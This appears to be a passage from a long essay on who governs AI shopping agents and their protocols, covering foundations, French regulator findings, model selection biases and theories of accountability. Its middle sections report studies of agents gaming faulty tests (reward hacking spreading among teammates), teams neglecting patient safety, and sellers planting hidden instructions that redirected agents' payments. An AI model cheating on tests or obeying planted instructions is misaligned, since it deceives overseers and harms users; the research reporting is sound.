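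The minutes also show that council members had debated a loyalty extension since March and by 10 April were cutting it down to basic uses so that it could ship sooner. A shop with an unusual rewards scheme would have to wait or write its own extension.

The Tech Council approves changes to UCP, but its vote doesn't put them into use. UCP released a new version on 8 April with more than 60 accepted changes, including shopping carts and signed messages. According to UCPChecker, Shopify moved all its shops to this version in four days, after which 99.4 per cent of the shops that UCPChecker had verified were using it. Shopify, rather than the council, decided when most of these merchants would adopt it. At the time, only 3 of 4,024 shops declared support for identity linking.

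On 5 December 2025, Soria Parra (2025) proposed in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* that only Lead Maintainers may put forward amendments to MCP's governance rules, which are separate from the specification. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve an amendment, after at least five days for comment. Soria Parra, who was a Lead Maintainer, both wrote and sponsored the proposal. He rejected letting any maintainer propose amendments, calling it a risk to stability, and a 30-day comment period, calling it excessive. The rule is now in force, so the Core Maintainers can block an amendment that would give the Lead Maintainers more power but can't propose one that would reduce it.

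### Foundations and the freedom to fork

AAIF argues for neutral governance on the grounds that when one company owns a basic component, everyone who builds on it has to accept that company's plans and release dates. A2A has more than 150 partner organisations, including direct competitors, and the foundation argues that they would not stay together under a protocol that one of them controlled. Public minutes and recorded votes also let outsiders see some of what insiders do. For example, UCPChecker could reconstruct the argument over scopes because the Tech Council publishes its minutes.

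If the Lead Maintainers used their veto to favour Claude, then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could fork MCP and connect their own assistants to the copy. They have enough engineers and users to continue it without the Lead Maintainers. The threat of a fork gives the Lead Maintainers a good reason to keep the large operators content, even though the rules let them overrule everyone.

The ability to fork a protocol mainly protects operators from one another, because a small supplier can't make a credible threat to do it. A hotel group could publish a better booking protocol, but it would receive no bookings through it until a large assistant adopted it. The more companies settle on one standard, the more a fork has to offer before anyone switches. IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025, which saved developers from supporting both but left dissatisfied users with one fewer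 alternative.

Critics also object to the sale of board seats. The day after AAIF's launch, Melvin Carvalho called it "a pay for access model" in a message that Cornejo answered on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list (*Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By August 2026 the foundation had 247 members (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026) but still only eight guaranteed seats. Even paying members had trouble taking part. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's own site, Pineda (2026) admits that the route from wanting to contribute to contributing had "stayed foggy". The objection to paid seats is weaker for MCP's text, which the board doesn't vote on, than for the choice of projects the foundation hosts.

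Private extensions weaken the foundations' case further. A hotel chain can add a UCP capability under its own domain without waiting for a Tech Council vote, but so can a large operator. Google could define an extension and select only hotels that support it. Forking UCP wouldn't help the hotels, because the requirement would lie outside UCP. This case is hypothetical, but Google already decides which merchants may use its checkout.

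A foundation makes an operator answer to other operators for changes to a shared protocol specification. It does much less to make the operator accountable to suppliers, because the specification does not cover decisions that can lose a supplier its customers, such as which suppliers to admit and how to rank them.

### Why the French authority wants open standards

The Autorité de la concurrence supports shared standards for agentic commerce (shopping in which agents carry out some or all of the steps). With a common protocol, a shop doesn't need a separate connection for each agent, so even a small firm can afford to sell through several platforms, and agents can compare more offers. In July 2026 the authority noted that no standard was generally accepted yet, though UCP was spreading quickly.

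The great majority of respondents to the Autorité's consultation feared that a dominant company, or a small group that included dominant companies, would capture a protocol and impose its terms on everyone else. Some online retailers expected that whoever controlled the standard would control the sector and could set excessive conditions for merchants and payment firms. The Autorité warned in 2015 that companies could use a biased standard to keep out competitors. It also sees a risk in how operators implement a protocol, since a shop can lose access to customers if an operator stops documenting or updating the connection.

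Its sixth recommendation is therefore that companies develop and maintain standards transparently, openly and collaboratively, so that no dominant firm has excessive control or influence. The standards should be as open as security and reliability allow, with open-source code and full interoperability.

UCP meets part of this, with open code and published minutes, but Google's two votes of three on the Governing Council are hard to reconcile with the rest. AAIF's board looks better, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three largest providers of assistants, hold three of its eight Platinum seats and can't outvote the other five. The opinion doesn't bind any of these bodies. But as the Autorité points out, EU competition law already covers agreements on technical standards, so a regulator could act without a new law against a protocol that shut out rivals.

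## What experiments show about steering

Between 20 and 30 May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which websites they used. The 350 opening questions, which it generated automatically and checked by hand, covered electronics (100), household appliances (100), transport (100), and hotels and other lodging (50). The other 200 were follow-ups about electronics and appliances, in which it asked for offers with prices from French retailers. It sent the questions through the two companies' APIs for software developers, with web search switched on.

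On the 100 transport questions, ChatGPT cited 42 different domains, while Gemini's count was 112. On the 50 hotel questions, the counts were 152 and 276. The two counts probably measure different things, so Gemini's higher numbers may not mean that a small coach company has a better chance of being shown to Gemini users. ChatGPT's answers contain citations, and separate metadata list the pages it consulted. Gemini returned only the list of pages consulted, so its 112 domains are presumably sites it visited, whether or not users would have seen them named.

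ChatGPT visited many sites that it rarely cited. For the opening questions, it visited Reddit 306 times and cited it twice, and visited Wikipedia 112 times and cited it 7 times. For the follow-ups, it visited Reddit 171 times without citing it, but cited the retailer Boulanger 42 times in 47 visits. A user who checks the citations will therefore find retailers but may miss that Reddit shaped the advice. The opinion's percentages for ChatGPT, which PPC Land repeats, are less reliable than these counts. The opinion reports the 171 Reddit visits as 48.9 per cent, which is their share of 350 questions, but there were only 200 follow-ups.

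For the opening questions, Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more often than any other site. It did so 68 times, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. Google may be favouring its own service, or its search engine may be good at finding video reviews. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the authority varied the questions and the assistant but nothing about the websites. The authority warns that the results have no statistical significance and that the APIs may behave differently from the apps. It also expects the method to become outdated once agents read merchants' catalogues directly.

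There is now plenty of experimental evidence that models favour some suppliers for reasons unrelated to merit, but this does not prove that an operator steers its users. Whether an operator could profit from such a bias and whether any operator has done so are separate questions.

### Biases in how models choose

The largest bias is towards the offer that arrives first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The shopping agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time under some conditions. GPT-4.1 gave the most balanced result, choosing the first offer 60 per cent of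 the time and the third 13.3 per cent when hiring contractors. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its menu.

A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses swapped places, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them almost evenly, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third one listed 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors.

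Bansal and colleagues also found that longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. They measured the customer's benefit as the value of a fully met request minus the price paid. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, this benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. An operator that forwards only a few offers may therefore help the user if it picks them well. However, nobody in this market learned from earlier purchases, whereas real customers might stop using an agent that bought badly.

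*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, 2025) did find a strong effect of position. The results may differ because these agents chose directly from what a mock retail page displayed, whereas the agents in the Microsoft market could question the businesses before deciding. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags, and analysed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was moved to the middle of the top row.

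To compare the influences, they fitted a model in which each product has a score, and the chance that the agent picks it is proportional to *e* raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score. This multiplies the odds by *e*^1.06, or 2.89, so a product with a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) rises to 24.3 per cent. The score also falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price, so the tag offsets a price *e*^(1.06/1.623), or 1.92, times as high.

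| Model | A 10% chance becomes, with a "sponsored" tag | A 10% chance becomes, with "Overall Pick" | Price rise offset by moving from second row to first | Price rise offset by "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | about 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | about 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 17% | 138% |

The agents were less likely to choose products marked as advertising and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed, even though the researchers had assigned the endorsements at random. An advertiser can still benefit, because sponsorship usually buys a better position. With two of the three models, a place in the first row raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than the advertising tag lowered it.

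These effects persisted when the agents read a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to also put price first weakened the effect of the endorsement, so users who state what they want get some protection.

The researchers have since tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A poster by Besbes and colleagues reports that both tags had effects in the same directions as before, and that position effects again differed between models. Similarly, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shift what shopping agents choose. But agents may depend on rank less than people do. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely, and a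 low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it did for people. The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

Models also have favourites among tools that do the same job. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather services, with 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each service came first once. An unbiased model would pick each service a fifth of the time. They measured the departure from this as

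δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that service *i* receives and *K* is the number of services. The result is the share of choices that would have to go elsewhere to make the split even. If one weather service gets 60 per cent and the other four get 10 per cent each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. A model that always picked the same service would score 0.8.

The seven models scored between 0.25 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) and 0.37 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for preference for particular services. The same calculation for list position gave scores between 0.17 (the largest Qwen3 model) and 0.50 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp). An operator can remove the advantage of coming first by shuffling the list, but shuffling doesn't remove a preference for a particular service. The best predictor of that preference was how closely a service's description matched the request, and small changes to a description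 could shift the choice.

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model mostly preferred the same services. This weakens the protection suppliers get from working with several operators, since a weather service that one model overlooks will probably do badly with the others too. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be less biased, since larger Qwen3 models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

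### What an operator could do with these biases

The researchers in these experiments decided which offer arrived first, where each product appeared and which tags it carried. In a commercial service the operator decides most of this, so the results indicate what an operator could do. If a marketplace delivered its own hotel's offer to a shopping agent two seconds before the others, an agent that behaved like those in the Microsoft market would usually accept it. The marketplace would not need to change its ranking formula or instruct the model.

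An operator that trains its own model can go further. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) full of material about one service, which strengthened the model's preference for that provider. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers adjustable influence over a model's answers. In its tests, a stronger intervention consistently gave the advertised brand more presence. The auction balances the platform's revenue against the user's benefit, much as the weight *w* did in the routing example.

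A simulation can easily exaggerate such powers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) scores each product as 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus a term for biases. The position effects add up to 1.30, while quality and price together usually move the score by only about 0.15. The simulation therefore has a built-in assumption that position decides most purchases. The paper bases this assumption on earlier measurements, but the assumption fits poorly with the almost even choices Bansal and colleagues observed when they reordered search results.

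Users can resist some kinds of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four experiments from an earlier study of sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. In every experiment, a user request of about thirty tokens removed the models' tilt toward the sponsor, except for harmful sponsored products, for which the paper finds no such remedy. But a user who doesn't suspect a sponsor has little reason to make the request. The request also may not work against steering by position, since the agents in the mock shop still favoured the top of the page when told to ignore position.

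Suppliers can also exploit the biases. When a second AI model rewrote one product's description in the mock shop, its market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the buying. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had a very large one. In the Microsoft market, some restaurants hid false instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to these restaurants, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. OpenAI's ban on descriptions that urge the model to prefer a plugin therefore addresses a real problem.

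Operators could also reduce the biases easily. An orchestrator can wait for all the offers and shuffle them before the model reads them. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest selecting the tools that suit the request and then picking one at random, which greatly reduced the bias in their tests. But an operator whose own service benefits from a bias has little reason to fix it. Outsiders cannot tell whether an operator knowingly left such a bias in place or never checked for it.

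### How the design of a group changes its agents

An orchestrator often has several agents work on one request and decides what each agent sees of the others' work. That choice can change how the agents behave even if the model and the rules stay the same.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

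Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

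Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. There, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where every agent in these networks followed the rule.

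Most of this evidence comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Four other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the results don't support a general ranking of companies.

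Agents in a team may also neglect a problem that they would deal with when working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody else. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

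A team of one manager and eight programmers chose safety less often than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee safe teamwork on another.

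Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Sharing a safety specification with the whole team had uneven effects on its own. The most reliable remedy combined the specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap in the news task. The experiments used only Claude models, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work.

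An agent may therefore pass all of its supplier's tests and still behave worse in an operator's team. The supplier can't fix this alone if the cause is a sentence in the operator's instructions or the lack of anyone in charge of safety.

### Whether an operator has steered its users

None of these experiments shows an operator steering its users for profit. Bansal, Besbes and their colleagues built their own markets and shops, and Blankenstein and colleagues wrote their own lists of tools. These researchers tested commercial models but not the ranking inside a commercial service. The French authority did study what two operators' systems retrieve from the web, but it had no information on payments, and Gemini's visits to YouTube have both an innocent and a suspicious explanation.

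Operators have a growing financial reason to steer. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026, according to PPC Land. A labeled ad next to an answer is not steering in the sense of the routing example unless the payment also changes which hotel ChatGPT recommends in the answer.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, gave up its advertising tests in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay ad-free. Such decisions remove one motive for steering, but an operator without advertisers can still gain by favouring its own products.

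## When platform control is government, and when it is unaccountable

An operator that has never steered its users could start at any time. Whether that possibility is wrong in itself depends on the kind of power the operator holds. People rarely mind that a baker could stop baking rye bread, but they do mind living under a ruler who could jail them, even if the ruler hasn't done so yet. Most operators' power is more like the baker's, though some are gaining power more like the ruler's.

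### What makes control a government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* that most American workers live under two governments, the state and their employer. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, summarizes her argument that workplaces are coercive and hierarchical, and that talk of free markets and equal contracts hides this. For Anderson, government exists wherever some people have the authority to give others orders backed by sanctions. It is private when it treats those orders as none of its subjects' business, giving them no say and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. By this definition, a dictator's state is also private, while a club run by its members is public to them.

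Suppliers are not employees, though. A hotel that sells through ChatGPT hires its own staff, sets its own prices and may sell elsewhere. Singer wonders whether even gig work calls for concepts beyond Anderson's, and suppliers are less like ordinary employees than gig workers are. A definition of private government that fits operators therefore has to include how much people depend on them. Here, a private government is a body other than the state that makes rules, enforces them and settles disputes for people who cannot leave without unreasonable loss. Unlike Anderson's definition, this one does not require the body to be unaccountable, so one can first ask whether an operator governs and then whether it answers to anyone.

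Government differs from market power, which is the ability to charge more or offer less without losing too many customers. A region's only cement plant has market power over local builders, but it doesn't tell them what to charge homeowners or expel those who disobey. OpenAI forbids suppliers from adding surcharges for ChatGPT customers, removes plugins that break its guidelines, and decides for itself whether a plugin has broken them. An operator can do all this without charging a fee.

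Ordinary ownership also lets people make rules. A shopkeeper may turn a salesman away for a poor reason, but the decision is about the shopkeeper's own shelves, and the salesman can try other shops. Ownership becomes government when the owner's rules settle how other people deal with one another and those people have nowhere comparable to go. Large social media companies, for example, have detailed rules for posts, trained staff to apply them and procedures for changing them, but a user who dislikes a rule can do little except leave or get a newspaper or politician interested.

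Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, defines governing as deciding on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that make up an institution or community. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, concludes from Lazar's lectures that companies that design and manage algorithmic systems are governing, so their choices should meet the standards of just government.

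An operator seldom needs to give orders. Lazar compares ordinary law to the banks of a river, which shape the flow from outside, and an intermediary's power to the bonds between the water's molecules. People can break a law against a purchase, but a traveller has nothing to disobey when an orchestrator leaves a hotel out of the options it presents. Lazar imagines a city, Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there has to obey, but residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide. Such software is also easier to change than a law. Lazar notes that Mark Zuckerberg could change how billions of people connect by deciding to alter Facebook's News Feed.

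One can estimate the cost of leaving a platform, but whether that cost is reasonable is a matter of judgement. Suppose a hotel has sales of 100, fixed costs of 80, and other costs of a tenth of sales, leaving a profit of 10. One assistant brings in 5 of those sales, half of which the hotel would get anyway. If the hotel leaves, it loses 2.5 in sales and its profit falls to 7.75. If the assistant brings in 25 instead, leaving turns the profit into a loss of 1.25. The hotel would then put up with any new rule that cost it less than the 11.25 it would lose by leaving.

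Many merchants would lose little by leaving an assistant now, because agents bring them only a small share of their traffic. They could lose a lot if that share grows as the Autorité de la concurrence expects.

### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, devised a test of accountability for European Union institutions that also works for companies. An actor must have a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be legal penalties or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still get results, because parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible.

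An operator can be transparent, consult developers and act conscientiously, and still fail this test. Publishing its ranking policy gives a forum something to work with but doesn't create one. Consulting developers before changing a rule lets them take part in the decision, but nobody judges it afterwards. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue of the actor from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold the actor to account. Suppliers who have only the operator's virtue to rely on have no protection if new managers lack it.

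A company can also be accountable for only some of its conduct. It may have to explain its finances to auditors and its handling of personal data to a regulator, without having to explain to anyone how it ranks hotels.

Agents make it harder to work out who should answer for a mistake, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel. The assistant's maker may blame the hotel's data, and the hotel may blame another company's search tool. The model may also have interpreted an ambiguous instruction in a way no employee foresaw. Lazar argues that such models exercise power themselves, because they do much of the interpreting of their makers' rules without human input.

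One solution Bovens describes is to hold the whole organisation to account, so that the forum needn't identify the individual at fault. When several companies took part, someone must first decide which of them has to answer. The operator is the natural choice if it is the only party that saw the whole transaction.

### The argument against unaccountable operators

The argument has four premises:

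1. Operators govern the suppliers and users who depend on them.
2. Those suppliers and users cannot leave at reasonable cost.
3. No forum can compel the operators to give reasons or make them face consequences.
4. Unaccountable government is wrong even when it is benign.

If all four are true, operators wrong the people they govern, and treating them well doesn't put this right.

Operators can govern suppliers even when the suppliers have agreed to a contract. A defender of the operators could deny this by borrowing an argument about employers from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who held that a boss who fires a worker does no more than a shopper who changes grocers. Anderson replies that by this reasoning Mussolini was no dictator, because Italians could emigrate. The possibility of leaving gives rulers a reason to behave well, but they still rule whoever stays. A supplier's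 consent does matter if it had good alternatives, but it is poor evidence that the terms are fair when all the large assistants offer similar terms that the supplier can't negotiate.

Even if operators need wide discretion, as the defender may add, that explains only some of their power. Anderson accepts that firms need it, because nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, but points out that this doesn't explain why employers have authority over workers' private lives. Similarly, an operator must be able to remove a fraudulent plugin at once, without a hearing, but the need to act fast against fraud doesn't explain OpenAI's ban on selling subscriptions through plugins.

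Competition is a more serious objection because it affects whether anyone is stuck. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in discussing social media regulation that dominant platforms' market power can disintegrate. OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout shows that agent operators can lose ground too. For most merchants the second premise is probably false in 2026, since agents bring them so little trade. It is more plausible for a developer whose whole product is a plugin for one assistant.

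Anderson replies that competition lets people choose their ruler but gives them no say in how that ruler governs. This arrangement resembles letting citizens of the communist bloc move to any country behind the Iron Curtain. Competition might improve how people are treated, but every option would still be an unaccountable government.

Besides exit, Anderson lists three other protections for the subjects of any government: the rule of law, guaranteed rights, and voice, meaning a part in the decisions. For suppliers, the rule of law could mean rules published in advance and a hearing before removal, except in emergencies. Guaranteed rights might include contacting their own customers. Voice might mean electing representatives to vote on new rules. A hotel chain with a popular website can rely on exit alone, because its threat to leave is credible. A guesthouse that gets most of its guests through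 one assistant needs voice, but at present it can only complain on a forum, with no guarantee of a reply.

Courts can question a company, judge its conduct and order it to pay, so they easily meet Bovens's test, and the third premise is too strong. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. But those standards have to come from legislation, earlier rulings or the contract. If the contract lets the operator rank plugins as it sees fit, it gives a judge little to enforce. A supplier also has to know that it has a complaint, and a hotel that the orchestrator passed over never learns of the request.

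Concern for reputation also restrains operators somewhat. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, citing Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public career collapsed after allegations of nepotism and corruption. A newspaper that caught an assistant hiding better offers could badly damage its maker. But the company could refuse to comment, whereas accountability involves a duty to explain. Reputation also protects people only against conduct that outsiders can see and care about. An operator that listened closely to its users might still keep a rule that ruined forty small translation agencies if the users never noticed. The third premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. For most routing and ranking decisions, a supplier has no forum that can demand an explanation unless legislation provides one.

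### Whether benign rule is still wrong

The fourth premise comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one, and its opposite is domination. On Pettit's best-known definition, people dominate others to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the others are in a position to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a power compromises freedom even if its holder chooses not to use it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master, where the slave is still unfree because the kindness depends only on the master. By the same reasoning, an operator with a perfectly fair ranking dominates its suppliers if only its own policy keeps the ranking fair.

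Many people will find this excessive, because they think power is objectionable only when it does harm and that a hotel that is treated fairly has nothing to complain about. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* also finds a weakness in Pettit's definition. A mugger in a park has the capacity to rob whoever walks past. If that capacity is enough for domination, the idea is far too broad, but if domination requires an actual robbery, the theory is about interference after all. Lazar also rejects Pettit's kind of freedom, arguing that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable, and would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference.

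An operator differs from the mugger because its power comes with its position and affects the same suppliers day after day. Lazar also offers a way to defend the premise without relying on Pettit. Anyone who governs must be able to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Good results are relevant only to what the power is for. Lazar applies this to the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar concludes that it lacks the authority to govern because the company alone decided to create it. The objection is about equality, since people who can't question or influence whoever sets their terms aren't that party's equals, even if the terms are good.

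This is more persuasive than the claim that a well-treated hotel is unfree, but it leaves open how much accountability is worth. Lazar accepts unaccountable power in a grave emergency. Outside emergencies, good results don't excuse it if people could make the power accountable without undue burden, because they could then have both good results and accountability. The practical dispute is therefore about how large the burden would be. An operator could give each rejected supplier a written reason with fairly little effort. Explaining every routing decision to every supplier it passed over would take far more work, and could expose users' requests to businesses those users never dealt with.

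Handing control to the state is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Roman republican tradition distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state. A regulator with unlimited discretion over assistants would replace private domination with state domination.

### Four cases

The two definitions give different results for different kinds of operator, and sometimes for different people who depend on the same one.

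| Operator | Does it govern? | Is it accountable to those affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer-run registry | Not while suppliers have other ways to be found | Usually not |
| Company's orchestrator for its own staff | Yes, the staff, but not outside suppliers | Depends on workers' rights |
| Dominant consumer assistant | Yes, suppliers that rely on it and users who can't easily switch | For some conduct, but rarely for routing |
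| Protocol foundation | Only in part, because operators do most of the enforcing | More to members than to suppliers |

Suppose five volunteers keep a public list of agents and leave out one they distrust. They owe nobody an explanation, so they fail Bovens's test completely, yet they do little wrong because the agent's supplier can publish its details on its own site or join another list. If the operator of a large assistant then decides to use only agents on the volunteers' list, the same refusal shuts the supplier out of a market. The operator chose this list and could consult others, so it makes more sense to demand an explanation from the operator than from the volunteers.

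An employer that makes its staff work through one orchestrator governs them, because they can escape it only by changing jobs. Anderson's original case was also about employers' power over their staff. Most American employees can lose their jobs for almost any reason and have little say in their employer's decisions. Anderson considers German codetermination, in which workers help run the firm, a highly successful alternative. A staff council that could demand reasons for a monitoring rule and block it would make the employer accountable in Bovens's sense. The employer doesn't govern the software firms whose agents it declines to use, because they have only lost a customer.

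A dominant consumer assistant governs the suppliers that depend on customers who ask only that assistant. Its power over users varies more. Someone who keeps a second assistant can switch quickly, but someone with years of history and standing instructions in one may find it hard to leave. ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, comes closest to this kind of dominance. It probably doesn't govern most merchants yet, though it may already govern some plugin developers.

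A protocol foundation writes rules that operators then apply in their own software. Large operators can leave by forking the protocol, but that doesn't help a small supplier. Members can question decisions and vote on some of them, while a supplier outside the foundation can often only read the minutes. A review procedure isn't enough if the reviewers are largely judging their own decisions, as Google and Shopify are when they hear an appeal against a change to the Universal Commerce Protocol that they supported.

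### Do agent companies gain coercive political power?

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that AI agents could concentrate political as well as market power in a few companies. George Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) presents the institute's argument. People increasingly get their news, including political news, through assistants, so whoever controls an assistant can influence what people believe. Colville argues that agents extend this power towards "potential coercion". The companies may come to control large parts of the economy and access to essential services, and could use this control for political ends.

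Claims of influence and claims of coercion need different evidence. An assistant that left a strike out of its news summaries would influence its users. A company would be coercing a city if it threatened to stop its agents from filing residents' benefit claims unless the council dropped a new tax.

There is good evidence that a few companies are well placed to become gatekeepers. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the companies' assistants, from Android and Gmail to Windows and Word, and says many of them steer users towards the company's own services. A newcomer can't easily match that. But six large companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, which is evidence of competition. Colville grants that the risks are lower when users can easily change agents.

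The claim about coercion is a forecast. It would come true only if users became unable to switch, essential services depended on agents, and a company, or a state with influence over it, were willing to make the threat. The evidence about product ties bears mainly on switching and doesn't show any company withholding a service to get its way in politics. Colville mostly uses suitably cautious words such as "could" and "may", but is too confident in predicting that commercial pressure and weak competition "will almost certainly" push dominant companies towards harmful conduct. Anthropic and Perplexity have both decided against advertising, but neither dominates the market, so their decisions are only weak evidence of how a dominant company would behave.

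On Pettit's account, a company could have coercive power without ever making a threat, so the lack of incidents doesn't show that it lacks this power. But the company would still need the capacity to cut people off from services, and it doesn't have this while they can reach the benefits office, the bank or the doctor without an agent. It would gain that capacity if these services closed their websites, phone lines and counters and dealt only with agents. A city could prevent this for its own services by keeping a counter open.

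## Neutrality towards suppliers and loyalty to users

Most proposals for restraining operators would require either neutrality between suppliers or loyalty to the user. Either duty, strictly applied, would have stopped the operator in the routing example from choosing agent C because C paid more. But the two duties often lead to different results, and people who call for neutrality don't all mean the same thing by it.

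### Four meanings of neutrality

Equal access means every supplier can connect on the same terms and through an equally good interface. A ban on self-preferencing stops the operator from favouring its own service. A ban on undisclosed payment lets suppliers pay for a higher rank only if the operator tells users. Ranking by stated criteria alone means only factors the operator has published can affect the order.

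Suppose an assistant lists hotels in Lisbon, and its operator owns one of them.

| What the assistant does | Equal access | No self-preferencing | No undisclosed payment | Stated criteria alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every hotel but quietly puts its own first | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Connects only hotels with over 100 rooms, then sorts by price, as it says | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists every hotel by a secret formula that ignores owners and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
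| Lists every hotel by commission, as it says, and counts its own at the standard rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assistant that sorts by commission passes all four tests but serves the traveller badly. It resembles an operator in the routing example that announces a large *w* and then sends the work to C. A stricter form of neutrality that barred any weight on payments would rule this out. It would still allow an alphabetical list, which is fair to hotels but little help to a traveller choosing one.

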